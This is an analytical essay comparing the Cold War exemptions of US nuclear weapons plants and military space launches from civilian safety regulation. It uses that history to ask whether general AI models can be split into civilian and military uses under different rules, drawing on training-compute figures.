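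The contractors stood to lose little money over safety. From 1957 the government covered their liability for nuclear accidents, and until Congress changed the law in 1988 the Energy Department couldn't fine them for breaking its nuclear safety rules. They could lose part of their annual bonus, but the bonus also rewarded production. In 1989 a new Energy Secretary, James Watkins, decided that at least 51 percent of the bonus should depend on safety, health and the environment.

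Military power reactors had a similar arrangement. Ponangi and Lutz (2025), in *U.S. Federal Oversight of Nuclear Reactors by NRC, DOE, and DoD*, write that the Army ran eight reactors between 1957 and 1976, mainly to power remote bases. The operator sent the AEC a report on each reactor's hazards. The AEC reviewed the report internally and gave its approval without publishing anything. In their words, the reactors were "not formally regulated, per se".

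Self-regulation can still be strict, as the Navy's was. Hyman Rickover's organization controlled the design of naval reactors, the training of their crews and the inspection of both, and it sent its designs to the AEC's outside safety experts for review. A 1982 executive order preserved the program's independence from the NRC. The Navy reports that it has never had a reactor accident. Missile submarines were as important to the arms race as anything the country built, so competing in it did not require the government to be careless. But the Navy had unusual reasons to be careful, since its crews slept a few yards from the reactors and an accident could have closed foreign ports to the fleet.

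### Hanford, Idaho and Rocky Flats

On the night of December 2–3, 1949, operators at Hanford deliberately released radioactive gas. The United States had detected debris from the first Soviet nuclear test less than three months earlier and wanted to practice tracking Soviet plutonium production from the air. Goodman, a physicist who studied the government's intentional releases, puts the amount at about 8,000 curies of iodine-131, a radioactive isotope that collects in the thyroid. The experiment, known as the Green Run, remained secret until 1986, and the government acknowledged its intelligence purpose only in 1993.

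"Green" meant that the uranium fuel was fresh from the reactor. Plutonium plants dissolve used fuel in acid, which releases the iodine, so operators normally let the fuel sit first to let the iodine decay. According to the presidential Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments, or ACHRE, cooling times of 90 to 100 days were common by 1949. Hanford waited only about 16 days for the Green Run. Iodine-131 has a half-life of eight days, so about a quarter of it remains after 16 days, but less than 0.05 percent remains after 90.

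Hanford had released far more iodine in the rush for the first bombs, when it routinely cooled fuel only briefly. Goodman gives roughly 700,000 curies for the war and the period soon after. Longer cooling solved most of the problem. It delayed the plutonium once, by a couple of months, and after that a plant with enough storage space could process as much fuel per year as before. Here a self-regulating agency adopted a major safety measure during the arms race because it barely slowed plutonium production.

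The harm to Hanford's neighbors is hard to measure. A federally funded study of about 3,400 people who had lived in the area as children found no link between their estimated radiation doses and thyroid disease, although the dose estimates were uncertain enough to hide a small effect. AIP's *Panel Releases Report on Human Radiation Experiments* (1995) records the advisory committee's judgment that secrecy and later dishonesty had probably done more damage than the radiation across the experiments the committee examined.

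The Army's worst reactor accident killed three men at the government's test station in Idaho on January 3, 1961. The reactor, SL-1, was a small prototype for powering Arctic radar stations. Its crew was reconnecting the control rods after a holiday shutdown. The job required lifting the central rod about four inches, but one of the men raised it about twenty. The reactor's power surged within a few thousandths of a second, and the water in the vessel flashed to steam and slammed into the lid. Investigators never established why he lifted the rod so far.

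The SL-1 reactor's design let a single control rod start a runaway reaction. In the months before the accident, rods had repeatedly stuck, and strips of neutron-absorbing boron had deteriorated inside the core. The contractor knew about these problems and kept the reactor running. But SL-1 made nothing for warheads and had no urgent deadline, so the accident is better evidence of weak supervision than of pressure from the arms race.

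Rocky Flats, near Denver, shaped plutonium into pits, the cores of nuclear warheads. Plutonium shavings can catch fire in air, and workers handled the metal in sealed glove boxes. On September 11, 1957, plutonium ignited in a glove box in Building 771. The fire reached the exhaust filters and destroyed many of them, and smoke carried plutonium out of the stack. On May 11, 1969, combustible radiation shielding fed another fire that spread through the main production buildings. It caused tens of millions of dollars in damage, and cleanup took about two years.

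Very little plutonium left the site in 1969. State-funded researchers later traced most of the plutonium outside the fence to the 1957 fire and to drums of contaminated oil that had leaked outdoors. Neighbors learned how far it had spread only when independent scientists sampled the soil after the 1969 fire.

The 1969 fire also interrupted pit production, so poor fire protection reduced US weapons output in the middle of the arms race. A stricter inspector might have prevented some of that loss. Safety rules don't always slow production in the long run, though managers with a monthly quota may think they do.

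### The cleanup bill

Much of the cost of the exempt programs came later. The Treasury Department's *Note 14. Environmental and Disposal Liabilities* (2026) puts the Department of Energy's liability for cleanup and disposal at $538.6 billion on September 30, 2025, down from $544.5 billion a year earlier. The Los Angeles Times (February 1989) gave a cleanup estimate of $81 billion for the weapons facilities, before inflation.

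The current figure covers costs from nuclear energy research and facilities still in use, as well as from warheads. Nuclear Engineering International reports that more than $417 billion of the 2024 total belonged to the office that cleans up old waste from weapons production and government energy research.

The total could be too low because it excludes the cost of cleaning up sites for which no feasible remedy exists, as well as some monitoring after 2100. The Department of Energy's *Agency Financial Report* (2025) says that the department's auditors qualified their opinion over parts of the estimate at four locations, including Hanford and Savannah River. The total could also be too high. GAO, Congress's auditor, reported in 2026 that treating Hanford's remaining low-activity waste with grout, a kind of cement, could save up to $210 billion.

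Licensed plants would also have produced radioactive waste, so the exemption does not account for the whole cleanup cost. But the weapons plants poured liquid waste into the ground and stored more of it in single-walled tanks that leaked, which made the later cleanup much larger. Self-regulation made warheads cheaper during the arms race partly by leaving this expense to later taxpayers.

### Outside law reaches the plants

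Judges narrowed the weapons plants' exemption by applying general environmental laws to them, but no court required the plants to get licenses. In 1979 a federal appeals court ruled that new tanks for high-level waste at Hanford and Savannah River did not need licenses, because the government had not authorized the tanks for long-term storage.

One of these laws delayed the production of plutonium. As part of the Reagan administration's arms buildup, the Department of Energy planned to restart Savannah River's L Reactor, which had been idle since 1968. The Natural Resources Defense Council and others sued, and in July 1983 a federal judge ordered the department to complete an environmental impact statement first. Congress demanded one too. The department also had to build a cooling lake of about 1,000 acres so that hot water would not run straight into a stream. The reactor restarted in October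 1985, about two years late.

The broader case concerned Y-12, a plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, that makes warhead components. In May 1983 the department admitted that Y-12 had released about two million pounds of mercury between 1950 and 1977. The plant had used mercury to separate lithium for hydrogen bombs. The Legal Environmental Assistance Foundation (LEAF) and the Natural Resources Defense Council sued under the Resource Conservation and Recovery Act, the main federal law on hazardous waste, and under the Clean Water Act.

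The case, *LEAF v. Hodel*, depended on a clause that keeps the hazardous-waste law from applying where it would be inconsistent with the Atomic Energy Act. The department argued that the clause exempted chemical waste from the whole weapons complex, and that compliance would force it to disclose classified information. In April 1984 Judge Robert Taylor ruled that the waste law applied to Y-12. He also found violations of the Clean Water Act but let the plant keep operating while it applied for permits.

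Even the government's lawyers had not fully backed the department. While the case was pending, the Justice Department advised that the waste law generally covered the weapons plants. Its opinion, *Application of the Resource Conservation and Recovery Act*, allowed relief on three grounds:

- a waste rule conflicted with a specific command of the Atomic Energy Act, such as the duty to keep weapons information secret;
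- compliance would prevent the department from carrying out work that the Act authorized;
- compliance would be inconsistent with operational needs unique to making nuclear material or components.

The opinion also denied states the power to block the plants by withholding permits or getting a court order. So the lawyers accepted outside rules unless those rules would stop weapons work. Congress had also allowed the President to exempt a federal facility from the waste law for a year at a time in the "paramount interest" of the country. No president is known to have used this power for a nuclear weapons plant during the Cold War, which suggests that compliance never threatened production enough to require an exemption.

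The department eventually accepted the ruling well beyond Tennessee. A few years later, GAO examined Hanford and found that the department had to comply with the waste law there too, apart from the Atomic Energy Act exclusions. The Superfund law on inactive waste sites had no such exclusions. Rachel's Hazardous Waste News reported that a 1987 federal rule put the hazardous chemicals in mixed waste under the Environmental Protection Agency and the states. The department continued to regulate the radioactive part at its own plants.

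On June 6, 1989, agents from the FBI and the Environmental Protection Agency searched Rocky Flats for evidence of illegal waste handling. The contractor, Rockwell International, pleaded guilty in 1992 to crimes under the waste and clean-water laws and paid $18.5 million. Later in June 1989, Watkins announced a plan that the Los Angeles Times' *'New Course' in Nuclear Safety Disclosed* described as replacing a failed system of protecting health and the environment. His nominee to run weapons production was Victor Stello, formerly the NRC's staff chief.

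### The shutdowns and the safety board

By then much of the weapons complex had stopped. The explosion at Chernobyl in April 1986 drew attention to N Reactor at Hanford, which also used graphite to sustain its chain reaction and had no containment building of the kind American power stations have. After expert reviews, the Department of Energy shut N Reactor in January 1987 for safety improvements. In February 1988 it decided not to restart the reactor.

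At Savannah River, experts doubted that the emergency cooling could handle a serious accident, and the department reduced the reactors' power. In August 1988 operators trying to restart P Reactor saw its power rise unexpectedly and continued before they understood why. The department soon halted that reactor too, and tritium production stopped. That autumn a congressional inquiry released a list by Du Pont, the site's contractor, of 30 serious reactor incidents there since the 1950s. Du Pont said it had reported them to the government, but the public had never heard of them.

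In October 1988 the department closed Building 771 at Rocky Flats after an incident exposed three people to radioactive material. Time's *Bad Scene at Rocky Flats* reported that Energy Secretary John Herrington had assured President Reagan that the country could still make nuclear bombs. Herrington hoped to restart a Savannah River reactor as early as late December.

Congress had created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board a few weeks earlier, in the defense authorization law of September 1988. Its five members review the department's safety standards, investigate problems and make public recommendations. The Energy Secretary must accept or reject each recommendation publicly and give reasons. The board cannot license a plant or fine a contractor. Congress also excluded naval reactors from the board's oversight.

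If a recommendation would affect the Secretary's ability to meet the year's stockpile requirements, the law requires the Secretary to report this to the President and Congress. The board thus brought outside scrutiny while leaving the final decision to elected officials and their appointees. Its strength came from publicity, which the old system had lacked. One of its first recommendations, in 1990, concerned training operators at Savannah River before any reactor there restarted.

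The loss of output was large. The department spent heavily on repairing K Reactor at Savannah River, ran it briefly in 1992 and never returned it to regular production. Rocky Flats stopped making pits in late 1989 for safety work. Officials expected the halt to be temporary, but production never resumed. Production of the W88, the newest warhead for submarine missiles, ended at about 400, and the Navy used older warheads on many of its missiles.

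Outside oversight accounts for only part of this. The department ordered the main shutdowns itself, under pressure from Congress, outside experts and the press, and the board did not start work until late 1989. The Savannah River reactors dated from the 1950s and were wearing out. Decades of postponed repairs also made meeting modern standards far more expensive than it would have been in a well-kept plant.

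Officials accepted the delays. Watkins, a retired admiral, told senators in February 1989 that defense and environmental protection were "mutually compatible objectives", the Los Angeles Times reported. The three main production plants were closed, and he chose to wait for safety improvements rather than press to reopen them at once. In budget testimony two years later, he acknowledged severe cuts to the weapons production complex.

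### How much the rivalry had eased

The obvious objection to this evidence is that the government could more easily be this patient by 1988. Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev had signed a treaty in December 1987 to eliminate their countries' intermediate-range missiles. In February 1988 Herrington told Congress that the country was "awash in plutonium". Plutonium lasts for thousands of years, and the government could recover it from retired warheads. Closing N Reactor therefore ended a supply of new plutonium that the arsenal no longer needed much.

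Lawmakers were also turning against new plants. In 1989 the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC) urged Congress to stop a planned factory in Idaho that would have used lasers to purify plutonium for weapons. The program would have cost about $3 billion. NRDC opposed the weapons buildup, so its claims alone are weak evidence, but it could point to serious doubts raised in Congress in 1988.

Tritium fits this explanation less well, because it decays and a long shutdown would eventually have weakened the arsenal. Herrington wanted production to resume within months, and his successors spent years trying to restore it. Retired warheads supplied enough tritium in the meantime, and deep arms cuts after 1991 made the looming shortage manageable. Officials who accepted the first delays could not have known those cuts were coming.

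An easing of the rivalry is a weaker explanation for the court rulings, because judges applied environmental law to L Reactor and Y-12 in 1983 and 1984, during the Reagan buildup and some of the worst years of relations with Moscow. The law bound work that was critical to the arms race, and at L Reactor it delayed the production of new plutonium. The third premise is therefore too strong if it means that such work was always free of outside rules. But the executive branch resisted in both cases, and the burden on the programs was modest.

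The much larger losses of 1987–1989 came when the government had plenty of plutonium and a less threatening rival. This roughly fits the objection, since a government in a race should accept rules more readily when they require less sacrifice. Still, the government tolerated some sacrifice in weapons production itself.

### Commercial designs on the exempt route

After the Cold War, the government kept the exemption through its power to authorize its own reactors. For decades the Department of Energy used that power mostly for research reactors at its laboratories. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the department to approve at least three test reactors from private developers and set July 4, 2026, as the target for their first chain reactions. That August the department chose 11 projects from 10 companies for its Reactor Pilot Program. Ponangi and Lutz call the pace and scale unprecedented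 for the department.

While the program was getting started, the department rewrote the safety rules it would apply. NPR's *The Trump administration has secretly rewritten nuclear safety rules* (2026) found that officials had cut more than 750 pages, about two thirds of the original text. They loosened protections for groundwater and raised the worker radiation dose that triggers an official accident investigation. The companies received the new rules months before the public did. The department said removing unnecessary regulation would increase innovation "without jeopardizing safety". Christopher Hanson, a former NRC chairman whom Trump had fired, said relaxing standards in secret was a poor way to earn public trust.

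In February 2026 the department also created a way for advanced reactors to avoid a full environmental review, as Common Dreams' *'Making America Unsafe Again'* reported. The same kind of review had held up L Reactor in 1983.

The program produced reactors quickly. Antares Nuclear's Mark-0 achieved a chain reaction at Idaho National Laboratory on June 4, 2026, though at essentially zero power. Valar Atomics followed in Utah that month with the first such reactor outside the national laboratories, according to Breakthrough Journal's *From Paper to Real-Life Reactors*. According to World Nuclear News' *US test reactor cleared for operations* (2026), Oklo started a test reactor in Texas in August, less than a year after breaking ground. The department cleared it for unrestricted operation in November.

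Supporters argue that developers need to test a design before building a commercial plant, and Breakthrough Journal stresses that the pilot reactors are not commercial. In some cases, though, the difference is small. The Vanguard USA's *Last Energy's Texas pilot reactor clears DOE safety analysis* (2026) reports that Last Energy's pilot uses the same full-scale core as the plant it intends to sell, and that each company in the program pays all its own costs.

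The government treats the pilot reactors as research under its own authority. This does not fit easily with the U.S. Code, which exempts work done for the government but puts some commercial demonstration reactors under the NRC. A privately owned and funded reactor, built to prepare a product for private customers, is still very different from Hanford, which made plutonium for the government's weapons.

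Military customers make the boundary harder to see. The Antares reactor uses the same fuel as Project Pele, the military's transportable reactor, and supplies test data to it. Rigzone's *Antares Successfully Tests Nuclear Microreactor* reports that the company expects to power military installations by September 2028. Reactors in the Army's Janus program will run under Army permits and may connect to the public grid. Ponangi and Lutz think military reactors that sell surplus power raise new questions for both regulators. But the military does not always take the exempt route, and a small reactor planned for Eielson Air Force Base in Alaska is to have an NRC license.

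Companies still need an NRC license to sell commercial power, but a rule the NRC finalized in October 2026 lets applicants use analyses and test data from exempt Energy and Defense Department projects. Applicants must still meet every NRC requirement and identify differences between the test reactor and the commercial one, according to the agency's announcement, *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing Using DOE and DOW Reactor Test Data* (2026). The plan had worried some lawmakers and outside groups, as Wilkinson (2026) notes in *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD data*.

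The value of the second check depends on the NRC's independence. ProPublica's *DOGE goes nuclear* found that more than 400 people had left the agency since Trump took office. ProPublica also obtained records of a 2025 meeting at which Seth Cohen, now the Department of Energy's chief counsel for nuclear policy, told staff to assume that the NRC would do "whatever we tell the NRC to do". If he is right, a developer that starts on the exempt route may never face a demanding civilian review.

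## Space: separate agencies, shared rockets

Civilian and military work were less separate in space than in nuclear technology. In 1958 the United States gave civilian and military space work to different organizations, but for years both relied on the same rockets. If the civilian space sector had strict rules during the Cold War, its history would show whether such rules can survive a race in which both sectors share hardware.

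### The division of 1958

The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October 1957. The following July, President Eisenhower signed the *National Aeronautics and Space Act of 1958*, which created the National Aeronautics and Space Administration (NASA) under a civilian head. Congress made NASA responsible for the government's aeronautical and space activities, except those "peculiar to or primarily associated with" weapons, military operations or national defense. It gave those activities, and the research they required, to the Department of Defense. The 2023 U.S. Code, published by GovInfo, keeps this division almost word for word.

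Congress left the President to decide which projects were civilian and which were military. A council that included the Secretaries of State and Defense, NASA's Administrator and the chairman of the AEC advised him. A liaison committee, with equal numbers from NASA and the military, handled everyday coordination. If the Secretary of Defense or NASA's Administrator thought the other was interfering with his responsibilities, and they could not agree, either could ask the President for a final decision.

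In August 1958 Eisenhower assigned human spaceflight to NASA, although the Air Force had its own plan to put a man in orbit. Spy satellites stayed with the military and the Central Intelligence Agency. In 1960 the Army's best-known rocket engineers, led by Wernher von Braun, moved to NASA along with the large Saturn rocket they were developing.

The 1958 Act divided responsibility for projects between NASA and the military but did not create different safety regimes for them. It authorized NASA to make rules for its own operations and gave neither body an outside regulator. There was no civilian licensing law, so military work needed no exemption.

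### Missiles that carried astronauts

At first NASA had no rocket of its own that could carry a person, so it adapted missiles. The 1958 Act already let other departments transfer "aeronautical and space vehicles" to NASA without charge, and its definition of the term included missiles.

| Rocket | Service as a nuclear missile | Flights with NASA astronauts |
|---|---|---|
| Redstone | Army, in West Germany, 1958–1964 | Two short Mercury flights, 1961 |
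| Atlas | Air Force, the first American intercontinental missile, 1959–1965 | Four Mercury flights to orbit, 1962–1963 |
| Titan II | Air Force, intercontinental, 1963–1987 | Ten Gemini flights to orbit, 1965–1966 |

NASA and its contractors modified each missile before putting people on it, mainly by adding equipment to detect failures in time for the crew to escape. Early Titan IIs also shook lengthwise as they climbed, and NASA and the Air Force disagreed about how much shaking was acceptable. The Air Force reduced it to about 0.6 g (0.6 times the acceleration of gravity), which a warhead could tolerate, but NASA wanted no more than about 0.25 g for astronauts. In 1963 the missile's managers resisted using their test flights to try further fixes because they did not want to delay the weapon. They eventually agreed, and a test that November met NASA's limit.

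The civilian user thus held the rocket to a higher standard than the military user did, and the missile program objected when meeting that standard threatened its schedule. This fits the objection's claim about how governments behave in a race. But the Air Force gave way, and the improvement went into a rocket that both organizations used.

NASA's Moon rocket, the Saturn V, was never a missile. President Kennedy had publicly chosen the Moon landing as the contest with Moscow, so the civilian agency was responsible for the work critical to winning it, unlike in the nuclear race.

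### Safety rules during the space race

Most of the safety rules for NASA's astronauts came from NASA itself. On January 27, 1967, a fire in a cabin filled with pure oxygen killed the three Apollo 1 astronauts during a ground test. NASA appointed the board that investigated the fire, then redesigned the hatch so that a crew could open it in seconds, removed much of the flammable material and changed the cabin's atmosphere for launch. No American flew in space for more than twenty months after the fire, although NASA kept testing rockets without crews.

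NASA accepted this delay in the middle of the race to the Moon and still landed there first, in July 1969. This is evidence against the idea that a country in a race can't stop for safety without losing. But it isn't evidence about regulation, because NASA decided for itself when to stop and resume, and the safety panel that Congress created in response to the fire could only advise.

The weakness of this arrangement became clear in January 1986. Engineers at the company that made the space shuttle's booster rockets warned against launching *Challenger* in unusually cold weather. Their managers overruled them, and no outside inspector had the authority to stop the launch. NASA went ahead, and seven people died.

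#### The range officer

At Cape Canaveral in Florida, the Air Force was responsible for protecting bystanders from falling rockets. An officer who worked for the launch range tracked each rocket's path and predicted point of impact. If the rocket crossed limits fixed before the flight, he sent a radio signal to destroy it.

This applied to both civilian and military flights. In November 1960 range safety officers destroyed a failing rocket carrying a Navy navigation satellite, and debris fell on Cuba. In April 1961 they destroyed a NASA Atlas about forty seconds after liftoff because it had not turned onto its planned course. Its uncrewed Mercury capsule escaped by parachute.

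Cape Canaveral still serves both sectors. Spaceline's *Cape Canaveral Launch Chronology 2010 to 2019* records the first flight of SpaceX's Falcon 9 on June 4, 2010, and four test launches of Trident II missiles from a submarine on June 8 and 9. The Falcon 9 took off from a pad where the Air Force had once launched Titans.

Range safety is the best Cold War example in space of a binding safety rule that covered work critical to the arms race, since it applied to missiles under development. The rule hindered that work little. An officer destroyed only rockets that were already failing, and although the safety limits ruled out some launch directions, the military could launch in those directions from its California range. The Air Force, which built many of the missiles, also wrote the rules, so they were not an outside check on the armed forces.

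They also did not cover missiles on alert, which carry no equipment for destroying them in flight. In August 1965, during the Gemini program, a fire in a Titan II silo near Searcy, Arkansas, where the Air Force was responsible for safety, killed 53 workers who were modifying the silo. A Titan II was therefore subject to NASA's standards when it carried astronauts, the range's rules whenever it flew from Florida, and the Air Force's procedures in its silo.

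### Licensing after 1984

For most of the Cold War, companies owned satellites but did not launch them. AT&T, for example, paid NASA to launch its Telstar communications satellite in 1962. When a Texas company called Space Services tested its own rocket in 1982, it had to deal with several agencies because no single one was in charge of approving the flight. It also needed an arms-export license because officials treated a launch as an export.

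Congress created a licensing system with the Commercial Space Launch Act of 1984. The act required the Department of Transportation both to protect the public and to "encourage, facilitate, and promote" the industry, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Commercial Space Launch and Reentry Regulations* (2025). The AEC once had the same double role in nuclear power. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), part of the department, has issued the licenses since 1995.

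When it reviews an application, the FAA considers public safety, conflicts with national security or foreign policy, the payload, insurance and environmental effects. It normally has 180 days to decide. It can inspect sites, suspend licenses and impose fines, and in 2024 it proposed $633,009 in penalties against SpaceX for allegedly breaking its license terms during two launches.

The Congressional Research Service notes that the FAA's rules are meant to protect the public and property, not to ensure that missions succeed. Congress has also restricted the agency's oversight of the safety of people on board. According to the FAA's *Commercial Space Transportation Activities* (2023), companies must tell passengers in writing that the government has not certified the vehicle as safe for carrying humans.

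The first licensed launch took place in 1989, according to the FAA's *The Star Power Behind a Commercial Space Launch License*. The agency's *Licensed Launches* lists 4 that year and 10 in each of the next two, for a total of 24 before the Soviet Union dissolved at the end of 1991. All 24 took place after relations with Moscow had begun to improve.

Space is thus a far weaker precedent than nuclear power. Power reactors needed licenses for more than thirty years of the Cold War, but licensed launches took place during less than three years of it. For most of the space race, hardly any outside civilian regulation existed for the rivalry to threaten.

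### Launches the government carries out for itself

The licensing law, in section 50919(g) of title 51 of the U.S. Code, now exempts launches and other space activity that "the Government carries out for the Government". *Unlicensed Government Launches* (2016), a post on the space-law blog Ground Based Space Matters, divides this into two conditions: the government must carry out the launch, and the payload must be the government's. NASA's shuttle launches of its own payloads met both conditions. A company that launches a government satellite under an ordinary service contract meets only the second, so it needs a license. The nuclear exemption is broader because it also covers contractors.

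The first condition is hard to apply because companies build most rockets and do much of the launch work, even for the government. In 1990 this led to a dispute over CRRES, a scientific satellite that General Dynamics launched for NASA on an Atlas rocket derived from the old missile. General Dynamics owned the rocket and got a license, but NASA thought the company didn't need one. The Justice Department concluded that no license was needed if the government was so substantially involved that it effectively directed or controlled the launch.

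Ground Based Space Matters criticizes much of the department's reasoning and warns against treating substantial involvement as enough, because many ordinary customers are closely involved in their launches. It suggests looking at whose employees are at the consoles, whom the mission director works for, and who can decide to stop the countdown. As of 2016, it considered the question unsettled.

In 2015, Congress clarified that carrying a government astronaut on a licensed vehicle does not count as an activity the government carries out for itself. FindLaw's *51 U.S.C. § 50919* gives the current text. The earlier version, quoted in Counsel Stack's *51 U.S.C. Chapter 509*, had no such provision. A company therefore can't claim the exemption just because it is flying a NASA astronaut.

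### One rocket under two regimes

The Falcon 9 routinely serves both sectors. In June 2026, the launch tracker Space Launch Now listed it for three privately owned satellites that connect to mobile phones and for NROL-179, a mission of the National Reconnaissance Office (NRO), which runs American spy satellites.

On January 14, 2017, a Falcon 9 took off from Vandenberg Air Force Base in California with satellites for Iridium, a private phone company. An earlier edition of the FAA's *Licensed Launches* includes the flight. The exemption did not apply because a company was launching for a private customer, even though the site was military.

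On December 19, 2020, a Falcon 9 launched NROL-108 from NASA's Kennedy Space Center in Florida. The NRO described the cargo as a national security payload that it had designed and built and would operate. Even so, the FAA's list shows a licensed Falcon 9 launch from Kennedy on that date, and NROL-108 was the only Falcon 9 flight that day. A month earlier, the FAA had also added insurance terms for NROL-108 to SpaceX's license for neighboring Cape Canaveral. The revision history in FAA's *Commercial Space Transportation License* (2023) lists them as $160 million for liability and $100 million for government property.

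So a spy satellite flew under a civilian license. Because the FAA's payload review excludes government-owned payloads, the agency could check the rocket's danger to the public without examining the satellite, which was the secret part of the mission.

Other launches do not need a license, though the FAA says only that "some" NASA and Defense Department launches qualify for this exemption. The Congressional Research Service says the responsible federal agency has authority over safety for launches conducted solely by the government. The table compares the arrangements.

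| | Company launches a private satellite | Company launches a military satellite | Government carries out its own launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| FAA license | Required | Required | Not required |
| FAA payload review | Yes, with exceptions for satellites that some other agencies regulate | No, if the government owns or operates it | No |
| Range safety at Cape Canaveral or Vandenberg | Space Force | Space Force | Space Force |
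| Authority over public safety after a mishap | FAA | FAA | Responsible federal agency |

The Space Force, which Congress separated from the Air Force in 2019, operates both ranges. GAO's *National Security Space Launch* (2025) lists range safety among the services the Space Force provides there to government and commercial users. Under a 2021 agreement, reported in RallyPoint's *FAA and Air Force sign agreement on commercial launches*, the FAA accepts the military's safety rules where they satisfy FAA regulations. The Air Force accepts the FAA's licensing decisions and adds no flight requirements unless national security launches would be affected.

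The military also checks whether a rocket is reliable enough to carry its expensive satellites to orbit, which the FAA's license does not cover. Another Congressional Research Service (2025) report describes the Space Force's certification process, which includes demonstration flights and reviews of major subsystems. Falcon 9 and United Launch Alliance's Vulcan have both passed.

Two rocket malfunctions in February 2026 show how the FAA and the Space Force use their separate authority. AeroSpace News' *FAA Clears SpaceX Falcon 9 for Launch Following Starlink 17-32 Investigation* (2026) reports that after a Falcon 9 upper stage malfunctioned on a mission for SpaceX's own Starlink network, the FAA accepted the findings of a SpaceX-led investigation and cleared the rocket to fly again four days later. Later that month, a Vulcan booster malfunctioned while carrying two Space Force satellites.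 The satellites were launched successfully, but Breaking Defense's *Space Force pauses national security launches on Vulcan* (2026) reports that the service stopped putting national security payloads on the rocket until the problem was resolved. The Space Force accepted this delay to its own missions without an order from a civilian regulator.

#### Rules for the flight and not the rocket

American launch law regulates the activity of launching. Whether a launch needs a license depends on who carries it out and for whom, so nobody needs to classify the Falcon 9 as civilian or military. SpaceX's license for Cape Canaveral, which expired in March 2026 when a newer system replaced it, authorized ground preparations only for "flights that require" an FAA license. The same crew could therefore prepare the same kind of rocket on the same pad under FAA authority one week and without it the next.

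The license also shows why such rules must take the rocket itself into account. Before each licensed flight, SpaceX had to report any problem on an earlier Falcon 9 launch that could affect public safety. The condition made no exception for earlier exempt flights, since a faulty valve is just as dangerous whichever customer's mission revealed it. Design changes also carry over to military flights, because SpaceX has little reason to keep making an old part once it has fixed that part to satisfy the FAA.

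Regulating each activity separately is manageable for launches because they are conspicuous and fairly rare. Each launch has a date, a place, an operator and a customer, and the FAA has time to review a license application in advance. This may become harder as launches become more frequent. *The Golden Age of Space Transportation Is Here*, from the law firm Hunton, reports that a presidential policy of August 2026 calls for American ranges to support more than 1,000 launches and reentries a year by 2030, up from roughly 200. Agencies can also disagree about which rules apply, as they did in the CRRES dispute, even though everyone knew who owned the rocket, what it carried and who had paid for the flight.

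## Why one general model is hard to divide

A Falcon 9 launch has a known list of customers, even when many share the rocket, so officials can decide which rules apply before it takes off. A frontier model can work for a bank and an air force at once, because its developer can run as many copies as its computers allow. To put civilian and military AI under different rules, a government would have to draw a line somewhere between the start of training and the use of the finished system. Civilian and military work share almost everything at the start of that process and much less by the end.

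### From training to weapons

Developers start with pretraining. They run huge amounts of text and other data through a model, which learns to predict, for example, the next word in a passage. Software repeatedly adjusts the weights, the numbers that make up the model, to improve its predictions. After weeks or months of training on thousands of specialized chips, the weights encode broad knowledge of language, programming, chemistry and much else. Anyone who has the weights can run and modify the model.

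Hardly anything about this stage of AI development is military. In *The GPT Dilemma* (2024), Hickey, then at OpenAI, examined how easily one country could tell another's civilian AI work from its military AI work at each step, a property called distinguishability. Hickey rated it low for data, very low for algorithms and low to medium for computing power. For example, computers that model the climate can also run simulations for military planners.

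Computing power is a little easier to monitor because it is physical. A large training run uses so much electricity and gives off so much heat that satellites and other sensors might detect it. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) thinks governments could concentrate on the 5 to 10 biggest companies. He points out that many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three suppliers, while each dual-use item that nuclear exporters jointly control has between 6 and 59. Pretraining may therefore be easier to find than a small enrichment plant. But an inspector who found it still wouldn't know what the model was for, and the developer might have no single purpose in mind.

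After pretraining, developers train the model further on smaller, selected datasets to make it a useful assistant or improve it in a particular field. This is the first stage at which a military version can diverge from a civilian one. In Hickey's example, a model that has learned to recognize objects in general trains on satellite and sensor data until it can spot an adversary moving missiles. An inspector would learn much more about the developer's purpose from this data than from the pretraining data. Hickey adds that this tuning costs far less than pretraining, so turning a civilian model into a military one could be inexpensive.

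Developers then add model safeguards, which are trained refusals, filters and access limits that restrict what users can get from a model. The public and the armed forces need many of the same safeguards, such as protection against hackers who hide instructions in a document. Other safeguards hinder military users. For example, an analyst studying an enemy's chemical weapons needs answers that a company would refuse to give a stranger. The company can change filters and access limits without changing the model's weights, but reducing trained refusals usually takes more training. In June 2025, Anthropic announced models for national security agencies that refuse less often when handling classified material.

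Hosting is the choice of which computers run the model. Most customers use the model over the internet, and it runs in data centers that belong to the developer or a cloud company. An intelligence agency may want a copy on a network with no outside connection. The building, the staff's security clearances and the secrets in the users' questions are then specific to the government, but the weights can be the same ones that commercial customers use.

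Finally, engineers connect the model to systems such as databases, planning software or weapons. Hickey rates software as moderately distinguishable and military hardware as highly distinguishable, because a missile launcher has few civilian uses and other countries can watch the tests. His example is Aegis, an American missile defense system whose narrow software handles short- and medium-range missiles but not long-range ones. By his account, Vladimir Putin supported its deployment in 2009 because it could do little against Russian missiles. A more general model might adapt to longer ranges, which would make it harder to reassure countries like Russia, although the interceptors would still need physical changes.

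### How much of the work is shared

Few developers publish how much computing each stage of training takes, but the Chinese company DeepSeek did so for two models. It reported about 2.79 million chip-hours for V3, released in December 2024. All but 5,000 of them went into pretraining, including an extension that taught the model to handle longer documents. DeepSeek then used the same pretrained weights to make R1, which works through problems at length before answering, and reported that this took another 147,000 chip-hours.

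These figures allow a rough comparison with uranium, where reaching reactor grade takes about two thirds of the work of reaching bomb grade.

| Product | Work up to the point where uses can part | Total work | Shared portion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 kg of uranium at 90% | 128 separative work units | 193 units | 66% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2.783 million chip-hours | 2.788 million | 99.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2.783 million chip-hours | 2.930 million | 95% |

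The AI rows count nothing after pretraining as shared, which understates the overlap. DeepSeek spent the hours after pretraining on skills such as mathematics, programming and following instructions, which a military user would also want.

The same consideration matters more for newer models, because developers now put much more computing into further training. xAI's charts for Grok 4, presented in July 2025, showed about as much computing for reinforcement learning as for pretraining. In reinforcement learning, a model practices on problems and training reinforces what works. xAI was training a general product, but if all of that practice had been military, the shared portion would have been only about half, less than for uranium. The comparison depends on how much training only defense customers need, which the published totals don't separate out. That amount is probably small when a company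 adapts a finished commercial model.

DeepSeek's totals also leave out its earlier research and failed experiments. Including them would probably increase the shared portion, since most such research aims to improve models in general.

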